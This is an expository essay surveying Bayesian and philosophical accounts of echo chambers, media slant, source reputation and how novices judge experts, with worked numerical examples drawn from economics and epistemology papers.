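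In the models so far, people choose from a fixed menu of sources. In Nimark and Sundaresan's *Inattention and belief polarization* (2019), Bayesian agents instead choose how informative a signal to receive and in which direction it should tend to err. More informative signals require more attention. Agents choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe, which Nimark and Sundaresan call the confirmation effect. Agents who are surer of their beliefs also choose less informative signals, and at the extreme completely uninformative ones, which they call the complacency effect.

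Together the two effects can, over time, split people who began with the same values and beliefs into two groups at opposite extremes. Someone whose early signals happen to favour one side will choose later signals that tend to favour it too, and will then lose interest in learning more.

The strength of the complacency effect depends on how attention is measured. The effect holds throughout if the attention a signal requires is proportional to channel capacity, which is the most information the signal could carry for anyone. It does not hold throughout if the attention required is proportional to the reduction in entropy, which is how much uncertainty the signal is expected to remove for this particular person. Someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty left to remove, so on the second measure even a very accurate signal requires little of her attention. On the first, it requires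 as much attention from her as from anyone else, even though it will probably tell her what she already thinks. The first measure seems more realistic in that an hour with a newspaper takes an hour whatever the reader believes, though a familiar argument may be quicker to read.

Attention can also run short after a person has chosen what to read. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, gives an example in which two people receive the same article about a claim and can either skim it or spend more attention reading it closely. Before reading, one thinks the claim is 70 per cent likely to be true and the other 30 per cent. Skimming reveals a weak clue, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and close reading adds a better one, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The weak clue might support the claim while the better one goes against it.

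After skimming, the believer is at 78 per cent and would guess that the claim is true. Close reading would give her a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time, raising her chance of guessing correctly by only two points. The effort is equivalent to a loss of ten points, so she stops. The doubter is at 39 per cent, and close reading would raise his chance of guessing correctly by 19 points. He reads on, finds the contrary clue and falls to 14 per cent. Both received the same article, but they began 40 points apart and end 64 points apart.

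Vaccari points out that this looks like the bias Lord, Ross and Lepper described in their death-penalty study, in which people accept evidence that supports their views at face value and look for flaws in the rest. In the example, close reading goes to whatever might change a decision, which is more often unwelcome news. But limited attention can't explain why the students in the study also rated the same research method as better or worse depending on which conclusion it supported.

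### When people also learn from one another

Most people get some of their news from other people. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (Hu, Li and Tan, 2021) models this as a game. There are two possible truths, equally likely, and two equally large groups of people. Each group has a default, the decision its members would make if they learned nothing. A person who decides wrongly loses 1 if she departed from her default, but only β, a number between 0 and 1, if she stuck to it. A lower β therefore means a stronger preference for the default. This preference is mathematically equivalent to a prior probability of 1 ÷ (1 + β) that the default is right.

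Each person has a fixed amount of attention to divide among two original sources and everyone else in the game. As before, each source sends a message only when the truth goes against its lean. The message then spreads in two steps. Someone who gives the source attention a receives it with probability 1 − e^(−a). Anyone who has received it can pass it on, and someone who gives that person attention a hears it with probability 1 − e^(−va), where v is how visible the person is. Following other people makes sense only if v is greater than 1 and they have given the sources enough attention themselves. Everyone then decides, and those who have heard nothing act on their best guess.

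In an equilibrium, nobody would do better by changing only her own behaviour. In an echo-chamber equilibrium, everyone follows only the like-minded source and people with the same default. Most hear nothing and become more confident in their default, while a few get decisive news against it and switch.

This isn't the only possible outcome. If enough people follow the source that leans the other way, someone might do best to join them, because so many of them could pass on its news. In that case everyone can end up following a single source. Hu and colleagues prove that, with other things held fixed, the echo-chamber equilibrium becomes the only one in each of three situations:

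- **The preference for the default is strong enough.** Sticking to it then saves more than a larger crowd of informants could offer.
- **Attention is scarce enough.** Other people have then read barely enough to be worth following, so a larger crowd adds little.
- **The population is large enough.** In a crowd of n people, each informant improves a person's chances by an amount of the order of 1/n², so all of them together add only about 1/n, which shrinks towards nothing.

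The theorem gives no thresholds for how strong, scarce or large is enough, but a numerical example suggests that a prior only slightly above 50 per cent can be enough. With attention and visibility both set at 2 and two people in each group, the echo-chamber equilibrium exists if β is at most 0.855, which corresponds to a prior of about 54 per cent for the default. With three people in each group, 52 per cent is enough.

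Hu and colleagues then replace the two slanted sources with one that reports on both sides, as the news site AllSides tries to do. In a large population, this makes everyone worse off. A person who hears nothing from a balanced source learns nothing from that, so she sticks to her default. As before, only news against the default is useful to her, because only that can change her decision. But now everybody can pass on either kind of news, so each person has twice as many informants to rely on and leaves more of the reading to others. So little original reporting then enters the network that everyone is more likely to miss news that would change their decision.

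The harm comes from people reading less for themselves, and it may be slight. With attention and visibility again at 2 and three people in each group, each person in the model has an 11.5 per cent chance of missing decisive news under the slanted sources and a 12.1 per cent chance under the balanced source. Someone who followed nobody and spent all her attention on the like-minded source would miss it 13.5 per cent of the time. The example gives little reason to fear balanced news sites, although it undermines the assumption that they must help. The model also leaves out any benefit people might get from news that supports their default, such as deciding sooner.

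Hu and colleagues do consider early decisions in a separate version with two people, two periods and a cost of waiting. The two people lean in opposite directions, each with 60 per cent confidence. For someone alone, reading the opposing source is best when the cost of waiting is between 0.064 and 0.111. When the two can learn from each other, both will read the opposing source only if the cost is between 0.106 and 0.111, a range about a ninth as wide. The range is narrower because each person's opposing source is the other's like-minded one. If both read the opposing source, either could switch back to the like-minded source and also hear what the other had found there, which makes switching more attractive. Learning from another person can therefore weaken Che and Mierendorff's case for reading the opposing source first.

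### More choices, fuller reports and unknown quality

Much of the case depends on the reader having only two options. The voter must choose between repeal and no repeal, so an opposing report that lowers her confidence from 80 to 55 per cent is worthless to her because it wouldn't change her vote. Many decisions have more than two options. An employer deciding how many people to hire, for example, would choose a different number at 55 per cent confidence than at 80.

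The last row of the two-expert table, where the prior for blue is 0.8 and the opposing expert is more reliable, can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the person states a number from 0 to 1 instead of guessing a colour, and her penalty is the squared difference between that number and the truth (1 for blue, 0 for red). Her best answer is then her posterior probability of blue.

| Whom she asks | Chance of a right guess | Average squared error |
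|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 0.160 |
| Like-minded expert | 86% | 0.119 |
| Opposing expert | 80% | 0.109 |
| Both | 86% | 0.088 |

The like-minded expert is the better choice when she has to guess a colour, and the opposing one adds nothing, but when she can give a graded answer, the opposing expert is better and hearing both is better still. If both experts had an error rate of 0.5, the like-minded one would still give the smaller average error for graded answers, 0.089 against 0.133. But a strong prior is no longer enough to outweigh the opposing expert's greater reliability.

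The reports' lack of detail also matters. If both outlets had the same evidence and published all of it, it would make no difference which one the voter read. A slanted summary is useful because it keeps the distinction her decision depends on and drops the rest. Che and Mierendorff show that, for a single choice between two options, a summary from a like-minded source can be as useful as the fuller evidence behind it. But someone who later faces a different decision may need what the summary left out.

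Most importantly, all these readers know how reliable their sources are. The voter can work out that the other outlet needs an error rate below 0.21 only because she knows that her own outlet's is 0.5. Real readers have to estimate both figures, and slightly overestimating the other side's errors can lead a reader to stick with her own outlet. Martinez and Tenev model a reader who doesn't know which sources are accurate and can judge them only by their reports.

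## The case from doubt about source quality

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that a Bayesian reader who is unsure how accurate a source is should think better of it when its reports match what she already expects. Accurate sources contradict the truth less often than inaccurate ones, so if she is probably right, they will also contradict her less often. The paper gives the example of a newspaper that announces the discovery of cold fusion. Most readers would conclude that its science desk was careless, not that the discovery was real.

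Suppose the voter is now 80 per cent sure that the wage rise cost jobs, and she comes across an outlet she knows nothing about. She gives it an even chance of being always right or no better than a coin flip. If it is always right, she expects it to agree with her 80 per cent of the time, and if it is a coin flip, 50 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the outlet is the good kind:

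after it agrees with her: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

after it disagrees with her: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

The unwelcome report cuts her confidence in the job losses from 80 to 57 per cent, and it also affects what she should read next. On a new question where she is 70 per cent sure, an outlet that agreed with her last time has an 81 per cent chance of being right, so reading it raises her chance of being right by 11 percentage points. An outlet that disagreed has a 64 per cent chance, which is lower than her own 70, so its report couldn't change her vote and she gains nothing by reading it. One disagreement is therefore enough to make her drop an outlet, even if she doesn't read for comfort.

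This way of judging outlets fails when she is wrong. If the wage rise cost no jobs, an outlet that is always right will contradict her, and she will lower her confidence in it to 29 per cent. A voter who is right 80 per cent of the time when she is 80 per cent confident will wrongly downgrade one in five such outlets. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang argue that a similar process produces lasting divisions over which sources to trust.

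People do seem to find sources that share their politics more believable. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30 per cent of conservatives thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News said, against fewer than 15 per cent of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20 per cent of conservatives and over 35 per cent of liberals. The survey can't show whether this pattern comes from judgements about quality or from a liking for agreement, since either would produce it.

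Gentzkow and Shapiro also reinterpret the death-penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which students rated a study as better conducted when it supported their view. A Bayesian who was unsure how good the studies were would do the same. But she would not become more convinced of her view, as the students said they did. If she thought two studies equally likely to be good before seeing their results, opposite conclusions would cancel out exactly, even though she would then suspect the unwelcome study of being worse.

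### Why outlets slant toward their readers

An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to report what its readers expect. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a few outlets always know the truth and report it. The rest have evidence that is usually right, and they can report whatever they like. Readers want only the truth, and outlets want a good reputation so that they can sell more news later.

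Take readers who are 80 per cent sure that jobs were lost, and an ordinary outlet whose evidence is right 90 per cent of the time. From the readers' point of view, an honest ordinary outlet would report losses 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), while a perfect one would do so 80 per cent of the time. A report of losses is therefore a small sign of quality, and the ordinary outlet gains by making more of them. If readers never find out the truth, it stops gaining only when it too reports losses 80 per cent of the time. Its evidence points to no losses in 26 per cent of cases, and it must misreport 6 of those 26, or about 23 per cent. With θ for the readers' prior and π for the accuracy of the outlet's evidence, the general formula is

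share of contrary evidence misreported = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) ÷ [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

The outlet would misreport a larger share if its readers held their belief more strongly. For readers who were only 60 per cent sure, it would misreport about 5 per cent.

Once ordinary outlets slant this much, they agree with readers exactly as often as perfect ones do, so agreement no longer reveals anything about quality. Outlets have a reason to slant this way because readers judge their quality by agreement.

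Readers are worse off as a result. Someone who follows the ordinary outlet's reports is right 88 per cent of the time instead of 90. Most of the harm comes when what readers already believe is wrong. If no jobs were lost, the chance that the outlet reports this falls from 90 to 69 per cent. The outlet can lose as well, because readers would pay more for honest reports. But it can't gain by choosing to be honest, since readers who don't know the truth would take reports that contradict their beliefs as a sign of poor quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that when perfect outlets are rare enough, forcing an ordinary outlet to report truthfully would make it better off and leave its readers no worse off. Rarity matters because honest reporting helps readers to recognise that an outlet is ordinary, which does little damage to its reputation if they already assume that nearly every outlet is.

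Mullainathan and Shleifer showed that news can be slanted because readers enjoy agreement. The model discussed here also produces slanted news, but its readers don't care about agreement, so the existence of slanted news is poor evidence of what readers want.

### What keeps outlets honest

An outlet that misreports its evidence risks exposure if readers often learn the truth soon afterwards. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that slant shrinks as such feedback becomes more likely and disappears above a certain probability. Weather forecasters get feedback within a day, and when they forecast a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time.

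Sport is a harder test, because fans want their team to win. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined the predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting odds. The editors picked the New York Giants more often than the average team but the New York Jets less often, which is not what we would expect if they were trying to please local fans. Writers at the *Boston Globe* favoured the New England Patriots somewhat, but they favoured other teams more. Readers of political news can seldom check a report against a known result. They cannot observe how many jobs would have existed without the wage rise, for example, so feedback is weakest on the kind of question that divides voters.

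Rival outlets can correct a slanted report. In one version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an outlet breaks a story and its competitors then learn the truth and report it. The more competitors there are, the more likely each reader is to see a correction, and with enough of them the first outlet stops slanting. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, by contrast, competition drives newspapers further apart. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that television coverage of George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 election was more even-handed in markets with more competition. But the result in their model assumes that the competitors know the truth for certain and have separate owners. If one company owned every outlet, each would confirm what the others had said, and adding outlets would change nothing.

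When an audience is divided, the model allows several outcomes. Both outlets may report honestly and share the readers evenly, or everyone may read one honest outlet. If feedback is weak, the market can also split, with each outlet slanting toward its own side. Each reader is then right to choose the like-minded outlet. With the numbers above, and if perfect outlets are very rare, a reader who is 80 per cent sure of job losses will be right 88 per cent of the time if she follows the outlet that leans her way. If she reads the other one, she will be right 80 per cent of the time, because even its contrary reports aren't strong enough to change her mind. She would do better still if both outlets were honest, but she can't make them honest by switching.

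Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, finds that competition can also make honest reporting harder to sustain. In her model, outlets don't know how good they are themselves, and readers may buy one outlet's news or both. Suppose each outlet is equally likely to be perfect or to be right 75 per cent of the time. The lowest probability of the truth coming out at which outlets will still report honestly is then:

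| How sure readers are | One outlet | Two competing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0% | 45% |
| 85 per cent | 90% | 71% |

Readers who are 80 per cent sure of their view will keep buying from a single outlet that contradicts them, because even then its next report is more reliable than their own guess. The outlet can therefore be honest without losing them. If two outlets disagree, readers who never learn the truth keep the one that confirmed their view and drop the other, which gives both outlets a reason to report what readers already believe. Readers who are 85 per cent sure would drop a single outlet for contradicting them. But if two outlets both contradict them, they take the news more seriously and keep buying from both, so an outlet that expects the other to be honest runs less risk of losing readers by being honest itself.

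### How far away should a report be?

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a report can only agree or disagree with the reader's beliefs, but most disagreements are a matter of degree. Martinez and Tenev ask how far a report must be from a truth-seeker's beliefs before they should refuse to hear it. Their reader does not know which sources are good, whereas Calvert's president knows which way each adviser leans.

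In the 2025 version of their model, the truth is a number and each source reports a number. Some sources are accurate and others are not, and the reader can't tell which are which. She picks a sampling radius, which is the furthest a report can be from her own estimate for her to hear it. She then hears one report, drawn at random from within that radius, and states a new estimate. Her loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the truth, so she does best by stating the average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is.

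The odds that a report x came from an accurate source are

odds after hearing x = odds beforehand × (chance of x from an accurate source) ÷ (chance of x from an inaccurate source)

Each chance is an average over all the values her prior allows for the truth. Reports from inaccurate sources vary more widely, so a report far from her estimate is more likely to have come from one.

Martinez and Tenev illustrate this with normal distributions, and their example can be applied to the voter. Her best estimate is that the wage rise eliminated 5,000 jobs, and her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1,000. Half of all outlets are accurate, and their errors have a standard deviation of 500. The other half's errors have a standard deviation of 3,000. (*Optimal Echo Chambers* describes the corresponding figures of 1, ½ and 3 as variances, but the pattern it reports appears only if they are standard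 deviations.) If there is no limit on what she hears, the odds that a report d thousand jobs from her estimate came from an accurate outlet are 2.83 × e^(−0.35d²).

| Distance of the report from her estimate | Chance that the outlet is accurate | How far her estimate moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0 |
| 1,000 jobs | 67% | 570 jobs |
| 2,000 jobs | 41% | 780 jobs |
| 3,000 jobs | 11% | 530 jobs |
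| 4,000 jobs | 1% | 430 jobs |

A report that 3,000 jobs were lost moves her estimate by 780 jobs, while a report that only 1,000 were lost moves it by 430. The second report would be more important if she could believe it, but she has good reason not to. A report of exactly 5,000 is the most believable but doesn't change her estimate. The best radius balances how credible a report is against how useful it would be if true.

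Working through the same example for several radii shows the balance:

| Sampling radius | Reports heard that come from accurate outlets | Movement after a report 1,000 away | Expected squared error (in millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 jobs | 65% | 710 jobs | 0.83 |
| 2,000 jobs | 65% | 590 jobs | 0.69 |
| 2,350 jobs | 64% | 580 jobs | 0.68 |
| 3,000 jobs | 60% | 570 jobs | 0.69 |
| No limit | 50% | 570 jobs | 0.72 |

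A radius of about 2,350 is best. It excludes many of the most extreme reports, so the share of accurate ones among those she hears rises from half to nearly two-thirds. Narrowing the radius further barely improves credibility. If the truth is far from her estimate, a narrow radius excludes the accurate outlets and leaves her with inaccurate ones whose reports happen to be close to her estimate.

Limiting the radius helps only a little. If she heard nothing, her typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) would be 1,000 jobs. One report from anywhere reduces it to 846, and limiting the radius to 2,350 reduces it to 826. Making the radius too narrow is a much worse mistake than making it too wide, since a radius of 1,000 leaves an error of 912. A reader who isn't sure what radius to use should therefore choose a wide one.

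### Why a narrower radius makes reports count for more

The third column of the table may look odd, because the same report moves her further when she listens to a smaller range of views. The reason is that a reader who knows her own radius should allow for what it keeps out. If 2,000 jobs were lost, most accurate outlets would report something near 2,000, which is outside a radius of 2,350 around her estimate of 5,000. She could hear only the reports that fell inside. A report near the edge may therefore be the closest she can get to a truth that lies beyond it. After each report, she should weigh every possible truth by

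prior × (chance of this report if it is true) ÷ (chance that a report falls within her radius if it is true)

The last term is small for distant truths, so dividing by it gives them more weight. With a radius of 2,350, a report 2,000 away moves her estimate by 870 jobs instead of 780.

Few newspaper readers do this calculation, but the benefit of the radius hardly depends on it. If the voter limited what she heard and then responded to it as though she had not, her expected squared error would still round to 0.68. Most of the gain comes from hearing accurate outlets more often.

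Martinez and Tenev conclude that showing people a wider range of views can backfire, because people then learn less from each report. They suggest this is one reason Twitter users did not become more moderate when Bail and colleagues paid them to follow the other side in an experiment. In the voter's case, removing a limit of 2,350 raises her expected error. But if her limit were 1,000 to begin with, raising it to 3,000 or removing it would lower her expected error. Whether broader exposure backfires depends on how narrow people's choices were to begin with, and we can't determine that from the theory alone.

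This argument depends on doubt about quality. If the voter knew that every outlet had a standard error of 500, any report would move her estimate four-fifths of the way towards the reported figure, however far apart the two were. A report of 1,000 jobs lost would bring her estimate down from 5,000 to 1,800. If she refused to hear it, she would miss the most important news she could get, and the other reports she heard would be no more accurate. If the outlets differed in accuracy but she could tell them apart, she could choose an accurate one and would not need to judge it by its conclusion.

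### Who loses, and when disagreement shrinks

The best radius is best on average across all the truths that the voter's prior allows, but it does not help every voter. The next table gives a voter's expected squared error for particular truths.

| How far the truth is from her estimate | No limit | Radius of 2,350 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 jobs | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 jobs | 2.42 | 2.29 |
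| 3,000 jobs | 6.46 | 7.19 |

The radius makes her estimate worse when the truth is more than about 2,400 jobs away. If her prior is sound, this will happen less than 2 per cent of the time. But it happens to the most badly misinformed people, who most needed to hear something different. They can't tell they are in this group, because their estimates seem reasonable to them, as everyone's do.

Echo chambers can also bring people's beliefs closer together. Suppose the voter has a neighbour who is just as unsure as she is but thinks 7,000 jobs were lost, and the truth is 6,000. If each hears one report with no limit, the gap between their estimates shrinks on average from 2,000 jobs to about 1,330. If each uses a radius of 2,350, it shrinks to about 1,240, because both learn more about the same true figure.

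This depends on both people starting reasonably close to the truth. If their estimates were 6,000 jobs apart, with the truth again halfway between, the gap would shrink to about 5,040 without a limit but only to about 5,230 with one, because each would be screening out most of the accurate outlets. So the claim that echo chambers reduce disagreement holds only for moderate differences, not the wide ones that people usually worry about.

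### How much the assumptions matter

In Martinez and Tenev's model, reports outside the radius take up none of the reader's attention. If she had to read a report to learn how far away it was, and then had no attention left for another, ignoring it could never help her, because by Good's theorem she could do at least as well by giving it the weight it deserved. The radius helps only because a better report replaces the one she turns away. She therefore has to know roughly what an outlet will report before she reads it. That is often realistic for a newspaper with a settled political line, but not for a single article with a neutral headline.

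The result depends just as much on her hearing only one report. A second lets her judge accuracy without relying on her own opinion. Suppose two outlets with independent errors both report that 3,000 jobs were lost, 2,000 fewer than she thought. The chance that each is accurate rises from 41 to 69 per cent, and her estimate moves by about 1,490 jobs instead of 780, because inaccurate outlets rarely report the same wrong figure by chance. A reader with time for several sources can therefore learn which to trust by comparing them. Extra time also changes the best choice in Che and Mierendorff's model, though their readers know how good each source is.

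Errors can fail to be independent in a less obvious way. If the voter formed her estimate by reading a certain outlet last year, and the outlet repeats its figure this year, the match is no evidence that the outlet is accurate. The same is true if the outlet and her friends all took the figure from one press release. Someone who has listened mostly to her own side for years will struggle to know how much of the agreement around her is independent.

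The case suffers more if inaccurate outlets ignore the evidence and report whatever the voter already believes, give or take 500 jobs. A report that matches her estimate exactly then has only a 31 per cent chance of coming from an accurate outlet, while one that is 2,000 jobs away has a chance above 99 per cent. She should therefore reverse her policy and distrust reports that match her beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro's ordinary outlets behave partly like this, since they shift their reports towards what their readers believe in order to look accurate. The case for a limited radius is therefore weaker when bad sources compete for an audience than when they make honest mistakes.

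Finally, the voter's confidence has to be justified. If her estimates are typically off by 2,000 jobs when she believes they are off by 1,000, the truth will be more than 2,400 away almost a quarter of the time. The radius of 2,350 then raises her expected squared error from about 2.9 with no limit to 3.0, although she thinks it lowers the error. It also excludes the reports that could have revealed her overconfidence.

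In *Echo Chambers*, Schmidt describes research by Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins on investors who favour like-minded sources, and suggests that seeking out different views may improve these investors' returns. If it does, they are listening to a narrower range of people than would be best under Martinez and Tenev's model.

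## What it costs to judge a source, and whether agreement may be used to do it

Someone with time for only one report has to judge the outlet before reading it. Goldman (2001) explains why this is hard in *Experts*. A novice who hears two experts contradict each other can't check their reasoning and won't have time to learn the subject before deciding. The voter is in this position when two economists disagree about the wage rise. She has to rely on indirect signs of who is more likely to be right, such as their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with them.

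### What a novice can check

A novice who watches two experts debate can't tell whether their premises are true, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence that the first has greater expertise. She has to follow a full debate to get this evidence, because a short news item leaves out most of the exchange. Judging experts this way also favours practised debaters, and a well-coached witness can easily sound better informed than an honest specialist.

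Credentials are quicker to look up. A degree shows that established people in a field found someone competent, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite their many credentials. Credentials also don't help someone choose between two economists who both have doctorates.

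An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But when someone is choosing between two experts, both often have something to gain. A whole field may also share a bias, for instance if its members exaggerate their findings to attract funding, and an outsider will struggle to detect that.

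Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an expert can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Someone who keeps making correct predictions that are hard to guess must know something. A novice can check this without understanding the method, but she has to find the old predictions and wait for the results. A juror can't do this during a trial, and the voter can't do it at all for the wage rise, because its true effect on jobs will never be known. She could check an economist's forecasts of next quarter's unemployment instead, but an economist who is good at those may still be wrong about the wage rise.

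### Counting heads

The voter might go by what most economists think. Goldman objects that the economists' opinions may not be independent. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a novice already knows that expert X believes a claim H, and then learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

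P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y always copies X, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement leaves the odds that X is right unchanged. The same is true if Y copies X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement raises the odds only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

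Suppose the voter starts out undecided and X, who is right 80 per cent of the time, says that jobs were lost. Her confidence in each case would be:

| What she then learns | Confidence that jobs were lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 80% |
| Y, who copies X, agrees | 80% |
| Y, who accepts 90% of X's correct conclusions and 50% of X's mistaken ones, agrees | 88% |
| Y, who is equally accurate and fully independent, agrees | 94% |

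Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this proof is not true in general. For example, most scientists who accept that the climate is warming have not analysed the data themselves, but they may have good reasons for trusting the specialists who have. Their agreement then gives a novice evidence about the specialists. This is consistent with Goldman's formula if the novice already knows how reliable X is. If she doesn't, it matters a great deal who has chosen to follow X and why. Either way, she has to find out how people came to agree, which takes more work than counting them.

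### Learning to read a slant

A well-informed source can still be hard to learn from. Someone choosing between opinion polls may learn more from a pollster with a known bias than from one with a larger sample and an unknown bias. The economists Sethi and Yildiz (2016) model this choice in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*.

Each person in the model has a perspective, which is what he or she would expect before seeing any information about the question at hand. The person's stated opinion mixes this perspective with private information. A listener wants the information but hears only the opinion, so she has to estimate how much of it comes from the perspective. The variance of the error in what she learns is

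1/π + 1/(π²v)

Here π is the precision of the source's information (one divided by its variance), and v is the precision with which the listener knows the source's perspective. She also learns about that perspective from each opinion she hears, so v rises every time she returns to the same source.

Suppose v is 0.5 for any outlet the voter has never read. Her own information and her usual outlet's each have a precision of 1. A rival outlet is better informed, with a precision of 1.5.

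| Outlet | Times she has read it | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0 | 1.56 |
| Usual outlet | 0 | 3.00 |
| Usual outlet | 2 | 1.55 |
| Usual outlet | 10 | 1.14 |

If both outlets were new to her, she should choose the rival. After reading the other outlet twice, she learns slightly more from it than from the rival. Once she has read that outlet ten times, the rival would need a precision of about 1.83 to be worth switching to.

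The formula doesn't include the distance between the source's perspective and the listener's. A socialist who has read a business newspaper for twenty years may learn more from it than from a new socialist one. So the model explains why people stay loyal to an outlet, but it explains a preference for like-minded outlets only if people got to know those first. Many probably do, through parents and friends.

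In Sethi and Yildiz's model, if people start with a good enough idea of one another's perspectives, everyone eventually consults whoever is best informed on each question. Otherwise each person settles on a few familiar sources and ignores better-informed strangers, and a population can divide into groups that listen only to their own members. This still happens when people plan ahead, because getting to know another source soon stops being worthwhile. But the model assumes that everyone can see how well informed each source is, so it doesn't apply to Goldman's novice, who can't see this.

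### Agreement as a cheap test

Checking an outlet's record and learning its slant takes work, but the voter can see at once whether the outlet agrees with her. Goldman's novice can't use this test because he has no opinion on the subject that he trusts. The voter has one, and if it is sound, an outlet's agreement with it is a sign that the outlet is accurate, as Martinez and Tenev argue.

Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, thinks people can't avoid using this test. Philosophers who study disagreement call someone your "peer" if they are about as well informed as you and about as good at judging the evidence. Begby points out that people have to decide for themselves who their peers are. If the voter has good evidence that jobs were lost, she should expect other sensible people with similar evidence to think so too. So if all she knows about two strangers is that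 one agrees with her and the other doesn't, she should expect the first to be the better guide. Begby assumes that her original belief is justified.

Begby also argues that if people disagree with someone on one issue after another, she may come to see them as "anti-peers", who are wrong more often than chance. She could then reasonably become more confident of a view when she learns that they reject it.

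This can happen, but it takes strong assumptions. Suppose the voter thinks a certain group could be right 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the time, and considers the three rates equally likely. She is 70 per cent sure of her view on each of five unrelated questions, and the group disagrees with her on all five. By Bayes' rule, she should then expect the group to be right only 31 per cent of the time. But if all five disagreements come from a single deeper one, such as how far to trust the government, they count as one, and she should expect the group to be right 45 per cent of the time. Political disagreements are often linked in this way. Begby treats that as grounds for distrusting opponents, but linked disagreements give the voter less evidence against them than the same number of unrelated ones would. If she had ruled out from the start that the group could do worse than a coin flip, no number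 of disagreements could lead her to regard its members as anti-peers.

Begby's wider defence of echo chambers is that political debate is full of deception, and people with little time need allies to protect them from it. Someone who gave every speaker an equal hearing would be easy to mislead. Begby accepts that a society may be worse off if everyone relies on allies in this way, but denies that any one person could fix it by listening more widely. The argument is meant to show that relying on allies could be rational, not that it usually is.

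### Trusting people who share your values

Political allies may also deserve trust because of their values. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that being partisan about whose word to accept is not always an intellectual vice. On moral questions, a voter has reason to expect people who share her values to give answers that are better by her own standards.

Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, extends this to factual questions. How much evidence researchers require before announcing a finding depends partly on which mistake they think is worse. One economist might report job losses on fairly weak evidence because she is worried about unemployment, while another waits for stronger evidence because he is worried about low pay. If the voter shares the first economist's priorities, that economist's summary may suit the voter better. This is a good reason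 to prefer an ally's verdict on whether the evidence is strong enough to act on, but a weaker reason to prefer an ally's figure for how many jobs were lost, since the correct figure doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Levy mainly discusses people who rejected vaccines and masks during the pandemic. Few people can assess epidemiology for themselves, so they rely on whoever seems competent and well-meaning, and they take shared politics as a sign of both. Levy argues that someone who believed a politician's dismissal of the vaccine could have reasoned just as well as someone who believed the health authorities. Levy calls such reasoning subjectively rational, meaning it responds properly to the evidence a person has, even if that evidence is misleading.

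Critics of echo chambers say that members grow more confident because each treats the others' agreement as fresh support. Levy replies that a Bayesian learns little from hearing what she already expected to hear. If a man's friends all believe that vaccines contain tracking devices, he gains almost no confidence when one more friend says so. He would learn much more if a Harvard epidemiologist said it. Levy adds that critics should treat denial and support alike. If members dismiss outsiders' denials because they expected them, they should give equally little weight to the support they expected from one another.

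This is right about Bayesians, but whether the speaker would have said something different if the facts had been different matters more than surprise. The man learns nothing from a friend who repeats the party line whatever the facts, or from an opponent who always denies it. This is Goldman's condition again, and to apply it the man has to know whether his friends are only repeating what they heard. If five of them got the tracking-device story from one video and none of them mentions the video, he may in good faith count them as five separate witnesses.

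### When good reasoning starts from misplaced trust

Even someone who reasons well can be trapped if she starts by trusting the wrong people. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes this trap from an epistemic bubble, which leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. He imagines getting all his news from Facebook friends who are professors of aesthetics. They would keep him up to date on the New York art scene, but he might not learn that his country was sliding into fascism.

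An echo chamber in Nguyen's narrower sense teaches its members to distrust outsiders. Nguyen's main example, drawn from a study by Jamieson and Cappella, is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who told listeners that the mainstream media were corrupt. Members of such an echo chamber may hear outside views every day and dismiss them, whereas someone in a bubble only needs to hear the views they have been missing. Records of what people read and watch can therefore show whether they are in a bubble, but not whether they are in this kind of echo chamber.

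Leaders can also prepare their followers for criticism. If a leader warns that outsiders will deny the group's claims, the denials confirm the warning, and followers may trust the leader more. Nguyen, drawing on earlier work by Begby, thinks they have some reason to do so. It can't be a strong reason, though, because outsiders would deny the claims just as firmly if the claims were false. By Goldman's standard, a prediction is evidence of expertise only if it would be hard to get right without expertise, and a crank could get this one right every time.

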